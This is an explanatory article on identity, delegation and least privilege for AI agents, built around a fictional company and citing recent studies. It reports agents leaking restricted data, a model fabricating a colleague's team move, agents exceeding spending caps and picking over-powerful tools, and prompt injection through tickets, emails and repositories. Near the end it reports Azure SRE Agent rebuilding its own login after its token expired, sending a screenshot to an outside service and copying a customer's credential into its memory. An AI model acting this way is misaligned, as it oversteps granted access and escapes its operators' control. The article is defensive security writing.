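A blueprint's credential can give access to many agents. Datadog Security Labs reports a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each customer's directory, though Microsoft exempts its own agent-building platforms from it. A supplier can also publish a blueprint for its customers to use while keeping control of the credential, so a credential stolen from the supplier could expose agents at many companies. Ordinary Entra applications carry a similar risk across companies, but each has only one account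 per customer.

A shared account's credential can also last a long time. Microsoft prefers a method that stores no secret, and it advises companies that use certificates to replace them at least once a year. Google Cloud gives each agent its own certificate, valid for 24 hours.

Microsoft recommends one blueprint per *trust boundary*, meaning a group of agents that already share a runtime, secrets, files and a network. If one agent in the group is compromised, the others probably are too, and four keys on the same disk are hardly safer than one. The advice is reasonable, but it means that protecting against key theft requires separate environments, not just more identities within one. Acme should run the ticket reader, which strangers can write to, in a separate environment from the server restarter, and give each its own blueprint.

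Every identity system has some component that can vouch for all the agents, like the issuer in Carleton's design. It matters how close to the agents that component runs. Under AIMS, the agent's program receives its own short-lived key, and the issuer's key can stay in a separate provisioning service. In Entra, the software that obtains tokens for the agents has to use the blueprint's credential. Microsoft offers a companion program that can do this in a separate container, which should help as long as the companion doesn't give the ticket reader a token for the server restarter's identity.

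### Is an agent a workload or something new?

Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as another workload. Jeff Lombardo, one of the six co-authors, argued in his IDPro article that the industry has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. He grants that agents are riskier than most software because they choose their tools while running, work across several organisations' systems in one task, and may exist for only seconds. He sees these as reasons to use the existing standards properly.

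Microsoft and Cisco want a new type of identity for AI agents. Microsoft says that its older application accounts suit software that behaves predictably. Matt Caulfield, who runs Cisco's identity business, told VentureBeat that agents are "a third kind" because they have broad access like people, act at machine speed, and lack judgment. Cisco's Duo therefore registers agents as distinct objects in its directory.

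Their products are much more alike than this suggests. Microsoft builds agent identities as a subtype of the application accounts it advises against. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents agent identity as a new type of principal, based on the workload standard SPIFFE. Cisco's *Zero Trust for Agentic AI* puts agents in the existing class of non-human identities, which is hard to reconcile with calling them a third kind of identity. AWS, where Lombardo works, keeps a directory of agent-specific identities and calls them Workload Identities.

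The disagreement is over whether the directory needs a separate category for agents, with its own rules, and whether an agent is the same thing as the program that runs it. There is no real dispute about how an agent should prove its identity.

DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* proposes that workload identity is enough if each agent corresponds to exactly one workload, a registry records which agents exist, and the identity survives restarts. Acme's four agents could easily meet these conditions, but fifty sub-agents inside one program would fail the first.

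But the new type helps least where the workload model is weakest, which is with sub-agents and with very large numbers of short-lived agents, such as one per meeting or document. It doesn't solve the sub-agent problem because outsiders still can't verify which part of the program made a request. For the short-lived agents, Microsoft itself advises sharing agent identities and having the application track individual sessions.

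The real advantage of a separate agent identity is administrative. A directory that can recognise agents can require a sponsor for each one and deny certain rights to all of them. AWS provides some of this control with ordinary accounts, advising companies to tag every agent's role and write an organisation-wide rule that stops tagged roles from taking on human ones. If someone forgets the tag, the rule doesn't apply. Entra sets the type when it creates the identity, which is safer, but a developer can still register an agent as a plain application, and then Entra doesn't govern it as an agent. AIMS seems to be right about authentication, and Microsoft and Cisco have a decent case about administration.

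There is little evidence that the agent identity type itself prevents harm. In Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), testers set up an engineer's agent as an ordinary application, and it received permission to read every salary in a company. When the agent had its own identity, it was refused. Okta, which sells such identities, says nothing else changed. But the second setup also used a different token exchange, which brought the engineer's own entitlements into the decision, and that alone could explain the refusal. Commercial interest doesn't settle the question either way, because employees of companies that sell identity or security products, including Okta, also wrote AIMS.

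### How common shared accounts and static keys are

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports the most direct figures, from an online survey in January with 228 responses. Forty-three percent of organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 52 percent used workload identities, and 31 percent let agents use human identities. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access* adds that 36 percent gave the agent its own identity. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

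These shares add up to 162 percent, so many organisations use more than one arrangement. The 43 percent is the share of companies that use shared accounts for at least some agents, so it doesn't measure how many of their agents use them. The press release also presents all these arrangements under the claim that most agents "borrow identities", but a workload identity may well belong to only one agent.

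Another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 44 percent of respondents used or planned to use static keys for agents, and 43 percent used or planned to use usernames and passwords. The survey was conducted with Strata, which also sells agent-identity software. Because the figures include planned use, they are an upper limit on current use.

IAMDevBox cites an analysis of over 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. Fifty-three percent of the servers relied on static API keys and 8.5 percent used OAuth. These figures come from published code, so they do not depend on what people say about their own employers. However, they are second-hand, and some of the servers may be hobby projects that no company ever ran.

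These numbers are all rough. In the Aembit survey, 85 percent of organisations said they had agents in production, while Cisco's president told VentureBeat that only 5 percent of enterprises did, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. Still, shared accounts and static keys seem to be common, since all three counts put them at around half of whatever they measured.

### Moving off the shared account

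AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* describes five levels of maturity, which can serve as a migration path for a company in Acme's position:

1. *Initial.* Agents share API keys or static tokens, some roles serve both agents and people, and there is no way to revoke access cleanly.
2. *Emerging.* Each agent has its own role with a consistent name, the company replaces credentials on a schedule, and logs separate agents from people.
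3. *Defined.* A central service manages agent identities, credentials are short-lived, and organisation-wide rules help keep agents out of human roles.
4. *Proactive.* Every agent's role has a ceiling on its permissions. Powerful rights arrive only when needed and then expire, and tokens carry the identity of the user an agent is acting for.
5. *Optimized.* The company derives permissions from records of actual use, automatically corrects what has drifted, and hires or assigns people to attack its own identity controls.

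The order reflects AWS's judgment and its product range. The second level already gives Acme most of what the four-agent example called for, because each agent has its own name in the log and can be switched off separately. The third shortens the time a stolen credential stays usable. Acme also has to delete the old shared key once the last agent has moved, or an attacker who has the key can keep using it.

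Agents' permissions probably need more frequent reviews than staff permissions. AWS warns against copying the annual schedule many companies use for people, because an agent's permissions can drift much faster as developers add tools and change prompts. By that reasoning, the longer end of Microsoft's 6-to-12-month range looks too slow for an agent still under development.

The first step up is likely to be the most troublesome. The shared account's log doesn't show which agent used which right, so Acme has to work out each agent's needs from its code and tools. It will miss some, and agents will get "access denied" errors. A common mistake, according to AWS, is to grant whatever was refused without checking whether the agent should have requested it. If an attacker gets the ticket reader to try to restart a server, the attempt produces the same kind of error as a forgotten permission, and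 an administrator who clears the error by granting the right gives the attacker the access they needed.

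## Acting for someone else: delegation and the confused deputy

Even when agents have separate identities, one agent can cause another to misuse its permissions. If a malicious support ticket leads Acme's ticket reader to request a refund, the refund issuer makes the payment with its own valid credential, and the request passes every check in the payment system. To catch the problem, the payment system would have to check who the refund issuer is acting for and what that party may request. *Delegation* means that a user or agent gives another agent limited authority, with both parties on record.

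### For whom the agent acts

Suppose Acme has a finance assistant that matches invoices with payments every night without anyone asking. In this job the agent acts for itself. It gets an access token with its own credentials, the token names only the agent, and the agent has whatever rights Acme has given it.

When Dana, a project coordinator, asks the assistant about her project's budget, the assistant acts for her. In the usual OAuth procedure, she signs in to the authorization server and approves the access, and the assistant then proves its own identity to get a token. The assistant never handles her password, and the token can identify both of them.

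If Dana gave the agent her login instead, it would impersonate her, and the finance system couldn't distinguish its requests from hers. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that agents should never impersonate users and should work only under a user's delegation. Requiring delegation would give the nightly job a responsible human, but the job would stop whenever that employee left or lost a permission. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to act on its own behalf, which seems better for scheduled work.

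### A token that names both parties

OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. The finance assistant sends the authorization server a token for Dana and a credential of its own. If both are valid and Acme's policy lets the assistant act for her, the server issues a new token. Decoded, it might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "login.acme.example",
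  "aud": "finance.acme.example",
  "exp": 1796468400,
  "scope": "budget.read",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/agent/finance-assistant" },
  "cnf": { "x5t#S256": "Zk3vQ..." }
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the subject, whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the actor making the request. `iss` names the server that issued the token, `aud` names the system that should accept it, and `exp` gives its expiry time in seconds since 1970. `cnf` holds a fingerprint of the agent's certificate.

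Before answering, the finance system should check that:

1. the signature comes from an issuer it trusts, the token is meant for this system, and it has not expired;
2. the certificate on the connection matches the fingerprint, so the caller is the agent that received the token;
3. Dana may read this budget;
4. this agent may read it for her;
5. the token's scope covers the request.

Services can easily skip the check on the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a proposed addition to the OAuth standards, recommends the check for security-sensitive access but does not require it on every request. A service that reads only the `sub` field treats the request as Dana's own, which amounts to impersonation even though the token is accurate.

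### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named the underlying problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story from the time-sharing company Tymshare. Customers there ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operating system let the compiler write to files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

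The customer had no right to change that file. The operating system allowed the change because it checked only the rights of the compiler, which had access only because it needed to save statistics. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that combines the name of a thing with the right to use it. Under this scheme, the customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

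An agent can also be a confused deputy when someone with few rights asks it to do something that only the agent may do. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in a simulated company. An employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question, such as what a project's third-quarter budget is. The assistant can search only a public directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent for HR, finance or security, which can read the full record. The employee doesn't ask for private data, and nobody attempts prompt injection. The specialist also has a tool for sending questions back, and the tool returns the employee's verified identity and permissions.

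The experiment used ten models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model played both agents in nine runs, three per department. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (78 percent). Specialists used the question tool in only six runs, always after reading the record, to ask things like which fiscal year the employee meant. The replies included the employee's permissions anyway, but no specialist used them to limit its answer.

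In one run, an employee named Alex was allowed to see six fields of a project's record. The finance specialist returned four more, including a sealed supplier bid of $2,437,910, and the assistant passed them on. HR specialists never disclosed a colleague's pay, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs. The models protected information that is commonly considered private, but the company's rules also restricted other information.

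Four models leaked in all nine of their runs, GPT-5.5 in three and Llama 3.3 70B in one. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean good judgment. In one Llama run, the specialist returned a meaningless fragment of code, and the assistant told the employee that HR had confirmed a colleague's move to another team.

The 78 percent figure comes from a system with almost no protection. Ma and colleagues sent no permissions along with the question, told the specialist to trust the assistant and answer fully, and put no limits on which fields it could read. They tested no models from Anthropic or Google, and nine runs per model are too few to rank the models. But the experiment shows that giving a model the means to check permissions is not enough to make it check them.

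### Three lists and their overlap

The remedy is to check the rights of everyone involved:

*effective rights = agent's ceiling ∩ user's rights ∩ task grant*

The symbol ∩ means that only rights on all three lists remain. The ceiling is the most that Acme ever allows this agent to do, and the task grant covers what the current job needs. Suppose Dana asks the finance assistant how much is left in the budget of her project, Aurora:

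| Right | Agent's ceiling | Dana's rights | Task grant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Aurora's budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read Aurora's invoices | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read sealed bids | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Approve payments under $500 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

Each refusal comes from a different list. The task grant was too permissive about sealed bids and payments, but the other lists blocked both errors. At Tymshare, checking the customer's rights would have protected the billing file.

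The same rule limits the damage from the malicious ticket. If Acme records the customer who wrote the ticket as the subject, the refund issuer can refund only that customer's orders. The customer could still lie about a broken kettle, but the refund policy has to deal with that.

The formula works less well when the attacker is not the subject. Suppose Dana's assistant reads a supplier's email with a hidden instruction to look up Aurora's budget and include it in the reply. The supplier has no rights at Acme, but the request counts as Dana's, and Dana is allowed to read the budget. Only the task grant can prevent the leak, by leaving out the right to read the budget or the right to send the reply.

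If the authorization server calculates the overlap and stores it in a token, and Dana then changes departments, the agent keeps her old rights until the token expires. Ibrahim and Li instead propose storing users, agents, delegations and resources in a graph and computing the overlap at each request. An agent may open a folder only if a user who can view it has delegated to that agent, directly or through others, and the agent has an active session in the part of the company the folder belongs to. Access ends as soon as either condition fails, but every request depends on the graph being available and up to date.

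Ma and colleagues repaired their simulated company by adding the user's access rights to each question. Ordinary code identifies the employee from the session, looks up which fields that person may receive, and attaches the list to the question. If the list is missing, the system rejects the question before the specialist runs. No restricted information reached the employee in 20 new runs, but with so few runs the true leak rate could be as high as 16 percent. All 20 used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in the original 90 runs, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the repair helped any one model.

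The repair also lets the specialist read the whole record and relies on an instruction to return only the permitted fields. A hijacked specialist could ignore that instruction. Removing the restricted fields before the record reaches the model would be safer. Filtering the answer afterwards is a poor substitute, because a search for the exact restricted values found only 32 of the 70 original leaks. Specialists had paraphrased the rest, for example by describing a budget forecast as "18% unfavorable variance".

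### Passing authority down a chain

Agents often delegate to other agents, and each step should only narrow the authority. Suppose Dana asks a planning assistant for a report on Aurora's spending. Only three rights are in both her own permissions and the task grant: reading Aurora's budget, reading its invoices and saving a report. The planning assistant passes the two reading rights to the finance assistant, which starts a sub-agent and gives it only the right to read the March invoices. Someone who hijacks the sub-agent can use it only to read those invoices.

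It is easy to go wrong with the ceilings. The planning assistant can save reports but can't read financial records itself. If Acme applied its ceiling to everything further down the chain, the finance assistant would be left with no rights at all. The planning assistant needs to be able to pass on a right that it can't use:

*authority passed on = authority received ∩ subtask*

*effective rights of each agent = authority received ∩ that agent's ceiling*

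The finance assistant can therefore read the budget and invoices for Dana, but not sealed bids, although its own permission ceiling includes them.

Each agent in the chain should get a new token rather than a copy of the previous one. The certificate fingerprint in the new token ties it to the agent that received it, so a thief who copies the token can't use it from another program. Kasselman and colleagues also advise against letting a tool forward an agent's token to the services behind it. The tool can exchange the token for a *transaction token*, which covers a single transaction whose details are fixed. An attacker who finds a transaction token for a $200 payment in a crash report can't use it for a $20,000 payment.

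The whole chain should also reach the log. Token Exchange can record it by placing one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "dana",
"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/agent/finance-assistant",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://acme.example/agent/planning-assistant" }
}
```

The outer field identifies the current actor, and the inner field identifies the agent that Dana asked first. Without the inner field, an investigator who found a strange query from the finance assistant would have to search other systems' logs to find out which agent requested it.

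Limiting each agent's permissions doesn't limit what several agents can do in total. In another EAIR experiment, a simulated customer asked five service agents for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Each agent could pay up to $20 on its own, and company policy capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, though none exceeded its own limit. After a repair that checked the running total before each payment, they stayed within the cap in all 20 new runs.

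### What the standards leave open

Existing standards cover much of this, but they don't fit together well. They differ even on where a token should name the agent. Kasselman and colleagues name it in the `client_id` field, which identifies the program registered with the authorization server. McGuinness objects that one registration may serve many agents, and that a request may pass through several programs. He therefore wants the `act` field to name the agent and the organisation whose naming system applies, since two companies could each have an agent called "finance-assistant".

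His draft also adds a label for the kind of actor, such as `ai_agent`, so a service can apply different rules to agents and ordinary programs. It sets out how the fields carry over from one type of token to another, and how a service can indicate that it supports them. It does not standardise how to decide whether an agent may act for a particular person. Acme can decide this internally, but if Dana's agent books travel through another company, the two companies need an agreement.

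There is also little assurance that a recorded chain is accurate. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that under RFC 8693 the earlier actors in a chain are informational only. A service has to trust that the latest issuer copied the earlier entries faithfully. A careless or compromised issuer could drop the planning assistant from the record or insert an agent that took no part.

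Several drafts propose signatures for each step. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) has each issuer sign a receipt for the actor it adds. In another IETF draft, the actors sign their own steps, and each signature links to the previous one. A June revision of the actor-chain proposal, by Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli (2026), offers six variants that differ in how much of the chain later services see and whether they can verify it. Acme, for example, may want its own investigators to see every agent but show a travel company only the last one. The April version of McGuinness's main draft was an individual proposal, due to expire on November 1, 2026.

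### A broker for hijacked agents

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) test whether the system around an agent can still contain it when an attacker controls everything the agent's model outputs. They ran LangGraph, a popular kit for building agents, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of two other kits, CrewAI and AutoGen. By default, none of the three restricts what a hijacked agent can do with its tools, so developers have to add their own checks. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules tie each token to one server, but they don't require authority to narrow as it passes from one agent to another.

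Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a short-lived token that carries narrower rights and is tied to the receiving agent's workload identity. The broker checks every tool call against that token and logs the delegation chain.

The evaluation compared the broker with a system in which agents share one broad credential and the model decides what is allowed. Four scripted attacks tried to misuse an agent's authority, replay a stolen token, gain extra rights and exploit a compromised sub-agent. All four succeeded against the shared credential and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with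 the shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop.

The drop from 8,100 to 1.5 mostly reflects the set-up, because one sub-agent had every right and the other had only one or two. The more useful finding is that the restricted sub-agent's reach stays the same as the company adds tools. But in a real company someone has to define those small grants, and the broker can't stop misuse within them.

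The checks are fast enough to run on every call, though a broker reached over a network would take longer. The tests didn't use a language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet connected the broker to any of the agent-building kits. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

One attack on the broker did succeed, as expected. In it, the attacker could present both the victim's stolen token and its workload identity. The broker accepts a token if the identity in it matches the caller's, so it can't detect an attacker who can pass as the victim. The protection against stolen tokens is therefore only as reliable as attestation, which AIMS covers under posture assessment. If attestation gives the finance assistant's identity to the wrong program, the broker will treat that program as the finance assistant.

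An attacker could also impersonate the victim if sub-agents share one program's key, or if a command tool can read the key file. Narrow grants still help because the thief gets only the rights in the stolen token, though these could be considerable if the token belonged to an agent near the top of the chain. The broker's signing secret, like any issuer's, needs even more protection.

### Agents that need more than their user has

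Restricting an agent to the intersection of its own rights and the user's can block useful tasks. An HR agent may have to read a confidential record that an employee cannot open in order to answer that employee's simple question about a colleague's availability. A help-desk agent resets passwords for employees who have no right to edit the account database.

Ordinary software handles password resets by giving employees the right to an operation instead of the data behind it. Every employee may request "reset my own password", and a program with rights to the database carries it out. The operation goes on both the employee's and the agent's lists of rights, so the formula still works. The operation has to be narrow, because a general "edit account" operation would let employees do to the account database what Tymshare's customer did to the billing file.

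Questions are harder to control. Ma and colleagues separate the right to retrieve a record from the right to disclose it, so the specialist can read whatever its own rights allow but can tell the employee only what the employee's rights allow. But even a yes or no can reveal a restricted fact. If an agent will tell Alex whether a sealed bid is above any figure Alex names, Alex can halve the possible range with each question and find a bid below $10 million, to the dollar, in at most 24 questions. The company would have to restrict which questions the agent answers from confidential data, and how often.

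Sometimes a user needs a real exception. Under AIMS, an authorization server can ask the user to confirm an unusual request, but Alex can't approve access that Alex doesn't have, so someone responsible for the data has to approve it. Ibrahim and Li describe a form of delegation that takes effect only when several people authorise it, which could suit a request to see sealed bids.

An agent that also acts for itself creates another risk. The finance assistant's nightly job needs rights that Dana lacks. If the model can choose between the token for Dana's requests and the agent's own token, an attacker who has hijacked the model can retry a refused request with the agent's own authority. The program around the model should choose the token based on who started the task. It would be safer still to run the nightly job as a separate agent, with its own identity and no way for Dana to send it messages.

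Even with these arrangements, some agents will become less helpful. In one run after the EAIR repair, the system rejected three incomplete requests to the finance specialist. The assistant used the public directory instead, reported that the budget allocation was pending and named the project's owner. Ma and colleagues found that the assistant still responded to the task in all 20 repaired runs, but an answer passed if it contained a single expected keyword. This test is too weak to show whether the employees got the help they needed.

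## What least privilege means for an agent, from tool list to single call

The effective-rights formula only helps if someone fills in its lists sensibly, and the hardest is the list of what the task needs. The rule for that list dates from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The rule also shortens investigations, because when someone misuses a right, investigators only have to check the programs that have it.

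One of their examples was an airline, where a reservation clerk may make or cancel a booking for a passenger the clerk can name, and a clerk at the gate may also print the full passenger list. The airline can set these limits because it knows what each job involves. Administrators can do much the same for an ordinary program by reading its code or watching it run. But an agent chooses its steps as it runs, so nobody has a full list of them in advance.

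*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store and share code. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to those two would be safe, but useless for a next task such as fixing a failing build.

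### Five places to cut

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's rights. Suppose Acme's refund issuer is handling a ticket from a customer named Lena, whose $45 kettle arrived broken:

| Level | Rule for the refund issuer | What the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The model sees four tools: look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund, start a photo checker | Restarting a server |
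| Step | A refund can come only after the order lookup and the policy check | Paying for an order that doesn't exist |
| Arguments | Refunds go up to $100, on orders by the customer who wrote the ticket | A $900 refund, or one on a stranger's order |
| Returned data | The lookup returns items, prices, dates and refund status | Lena's address or card details turning up in a reply |
| Sub-agent | The photo checker can open the one photo attached to the ticket | A hijacked photo checker issuing refunds |

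The tool list is the easiest place to reduce an agent's privileges. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as authority the agent already holds, and there is evidence that models use more of that authority than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three of the six had more power than necessary, such as writing directly to the employee database instead of using the HR system. In more than 30 percent of the tasks, six models chose a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

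The benchmark makes ordinary tools fail temporarily, so these rates are probably higher than in normal work. Labelling tools by how powerful they are helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a note on each tool's power to its description and instructed the model to prefer the least powerful. In their best result, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent. Removing the powerful tools from the list would have solved the problem completely, because the ordinary ones were always sufficient.

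A short tool list doesn't restrain an agent that can run commands and read a key, as in the earlier ticket reader example, so the services behind the tools need limits too.

At the step level, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a checker that stores the plan as a graph listing which steps must come before each step. The checker blocks calls to tools outside the plan and calls that come too early. If the tool is right but its arguments are out of scope, it flags the call. This part is ordinary code with no language model, so text in an email can't change how it applies these rules. It depends on a good plan, however, and research systems that derive permissions from a task can make them too narrow or too broad.

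Developers often leave out the argument level. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit. All three can restrict which tools or actions an agent may use, but none has a built-in check that examines the values in a call and refuses the call by default. An agent with permission to issue refunds can therefore issue one of any size, unless the developer or the payment service adds a limit.

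AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a product that can check these values at a gateway outside the agent's code. In AWS's example, a rule permits refunds below $500. Acme's version could look like this in simplified form:

```
permit
  who:    refund-issuer
  what:   issue_refund
  which:  support-gateway
  when:   amount > 0 and amount <= 100
          and order.customer == ticket.customer
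```

The AWS example sets only an upper limit, so it would also allow a refund of minus $1,000 unless the refund tool itself rejected it. In Acme's rule, `ticket.customer` has to come from the support system, because if the model supplied it, a hijacked model could name whichever customer owned the order.

Some services don't offer permissions as narrow as the task requires. *Least privilege for AI agents, a practical setup* (Dodds, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should post release notes to one channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. A Slack token lets the agent post to every channel its bot has joined. Dodds's product, Kody, can restrict which programs may use a token, so Acme could reserve the token for a small program that posts only to that channel. Acme could also create a separate bot and add it only to that channel.

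Since a model may pass on whatever it reads, as in the EAIR experiment, the lookup tool should leave out Lena's address. At the sub-agent level, the photo checker is exposed because the customer's image may contain text aimed at the model. If that text hijacks the photo checker, it can still report that an intact kettle is broken, but that costs Acme $45 at most.

### Temporary elevation

Lena's next ticket is about a $180 coffee machine, which is over the refund issuer's limit. Raising the limit permanently would expose Acme to larger losses on every ticket. With temporary elevation, the agent gets the extra right for this refund only:

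1. *Baseline.* The refund issuer can read the order and refund up to $100.
2. *Request.* Its program asks a permission service for the right to refund $180 on this order and gives the ticket number.
3. *Grant.* The service compares the request with limits that Acme set beforehand, such as never more than $500. A rule or a person then decides, and the service issues a credential for one refund on this order, valid for ten minutes.
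4. *Use.* The payment system checks the credential and pays Lena.
5. *Automatic return.* The credential stops working after the refund or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. The agent is back at its baseline without having to do anything.

Companies shouldn't rely on someone remembering to take the right away. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice.

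Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, a design in which an agent borrows elevated rights against a budget. Each right uses up the budget by the minute, and more powerful rights use it faster. The model can see these rates and return a right early. In a simulated example, an agent borrows the right to read some code, finds the fault after six minutes and borrows the right to change it. It returns both rights six minutes later, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its borrowed rights, whatever the model does.

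The simulation uses invented numbers and assumes that the model tries to save its budget. The experiment with labelled tools gives some reason to expect that models would respond to prices, but nobody has tested this with a running budget.

A time limit is also a weak defence against some kinds of harm. In the same simulation, a planted instruction causes the agent to borrow read access to one private repository after another. The budget stops it after eight repositories, but the agent keeps access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy the contents. At 5 calls a second, even the six minutes of write access in the repair example would allow 1,800 calls.

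### Caps on rate, spending and records

Suppose a software update causes the refund issuer to treat every complaint about a late parcel as a refund claim. Six hundred such tickets are waiting, each for a $90 order. Every refund is under $100 and goes to the customer who wrote the ticket, so every call passes the argument check. At one refund a second, Acme loses $54,000 in ten minutes.

To prevent this, Acme has to treat quantity as part of the permission. It could set these caps:

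- total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid;
- one customer receives at most $200 a month without review;
- the agent and its sub-agents together refund at most $2,000 in any 60 minutes and $6,000 in any 24 hours;
- they read at most 100 customer records an hour.

Under the hourly cap, the payment system pays 22 of the mistaken refunds, worth $1,980, and rejects the next. The daily cap matters if nobody notices the mistake, because $1,980 an hour adds up to $47,520 a day. The cap on records limits data theft in the same way, since each lookup may be legitimate even when making 50,000 of them is harmful.

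The period should be rolling. If the total reset on the hour, the agent could spend $1,980 just before ten o'clock and another $1,980 just after. The payment system also has to check the total and reserve the money in a single operation. Otherwise, if 50 sub-agents each requested $90 at the same instant, the system could check every request against a total of zero, and Acme would pay out $4,500 despite the cap.

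Caps can also delay legitimate refunds. After a product recall, Acme may owe refunds to hundreds of customers on the same day, and the cap would hold up those refunds until someone raised it. An attacker could use up the allowance on purpose to block everyone else's refunds. These delays are a nuisance for Acme, but they are usually better than an unlimited loss.

### Checking every call again

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object, and they were wary of designs that saved time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Between an agent's order lookup and its refund, an employee may close Lena's ticket or another agent may refund the kettle. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after its task has ended, and that a call that is proper as a task's first step may be improper as its fiftieth.

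Microsoft advises each service to recheck the caller's role and scope on every call, even if the program running the agent has already checked them, because any service that relies on an earlier check becomes the weak point. If Acme's payment system accepted whatever the support gateway sent, anyone who found another route to the payment system could skip the gateway's rules.

According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one at the service, which may have no information about why the agent is calling. Acme needs checks at both the gateway and the payment system, because the gateway has a record of which customer wrote the ticket and the payment system has a record of how much of the order Acme has already refunded.

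*Five Questions, Five Drills* (Wiggers, 2026) quotes a practitioner's test for stale rights. The tester revokes a parent agent's access while a sub-agent's tool call is waiting in a queue, then verifies that the call has no unauthorised effect. A system that checked permission only when the call joined the queue would fail.

### Harmless rights that are dangerous together

Even with these checks, an agent may hold a dangerous combination of rights. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

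Suppose an engineering assistant at Acme can read email, open internal files and write to a public code repository. A stranger emails to say the repository is missing its configuration file and asks for it to be added. The assistant finds the file, which contains a database password, and publishes it. It needs all three rights for its normal work, and no single call breaks a rule. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack much like this, in which text in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

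Checking combinations by hand soon becomes impractical, since 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Labeling each permission with a few properties is easier. The "rule of two" uses three properties: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change something. A session may have at most two of them.

In Parkinson and colleagues' design, a session keeps these labels after the rights expire, because the model may still have the private data in its prompt. In their simulation, the system refuses to let the agent publish anything even after it has lost access to the private code. A developer who wants to move private code to a public repository needs an exception from the owner. The design also depends on accurate labels. If someone marks a tool as having no outside connection when it has one, the system allows the dangerous combination.

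Dividing the rights among several agents doesn't necessarily help, because one agent can pass text to another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining the permissions of all a company's agents together at the design stage, to find combinations that need redesign or approval. An agent that can read someone's calendar, location and contacts may also infer things about that person that none of the three sources contains, a problem with no good solution yet.

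### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud services (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). Two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe the lessons of a year in production in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). Four failures led the team to change the design, and none involved an attacker:

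- When the agent's GitHub token expired, it read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to disk.
- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It came across a customer's credential in a code repository and copied it into both its report and its memory, where it added a reminder not to use it.
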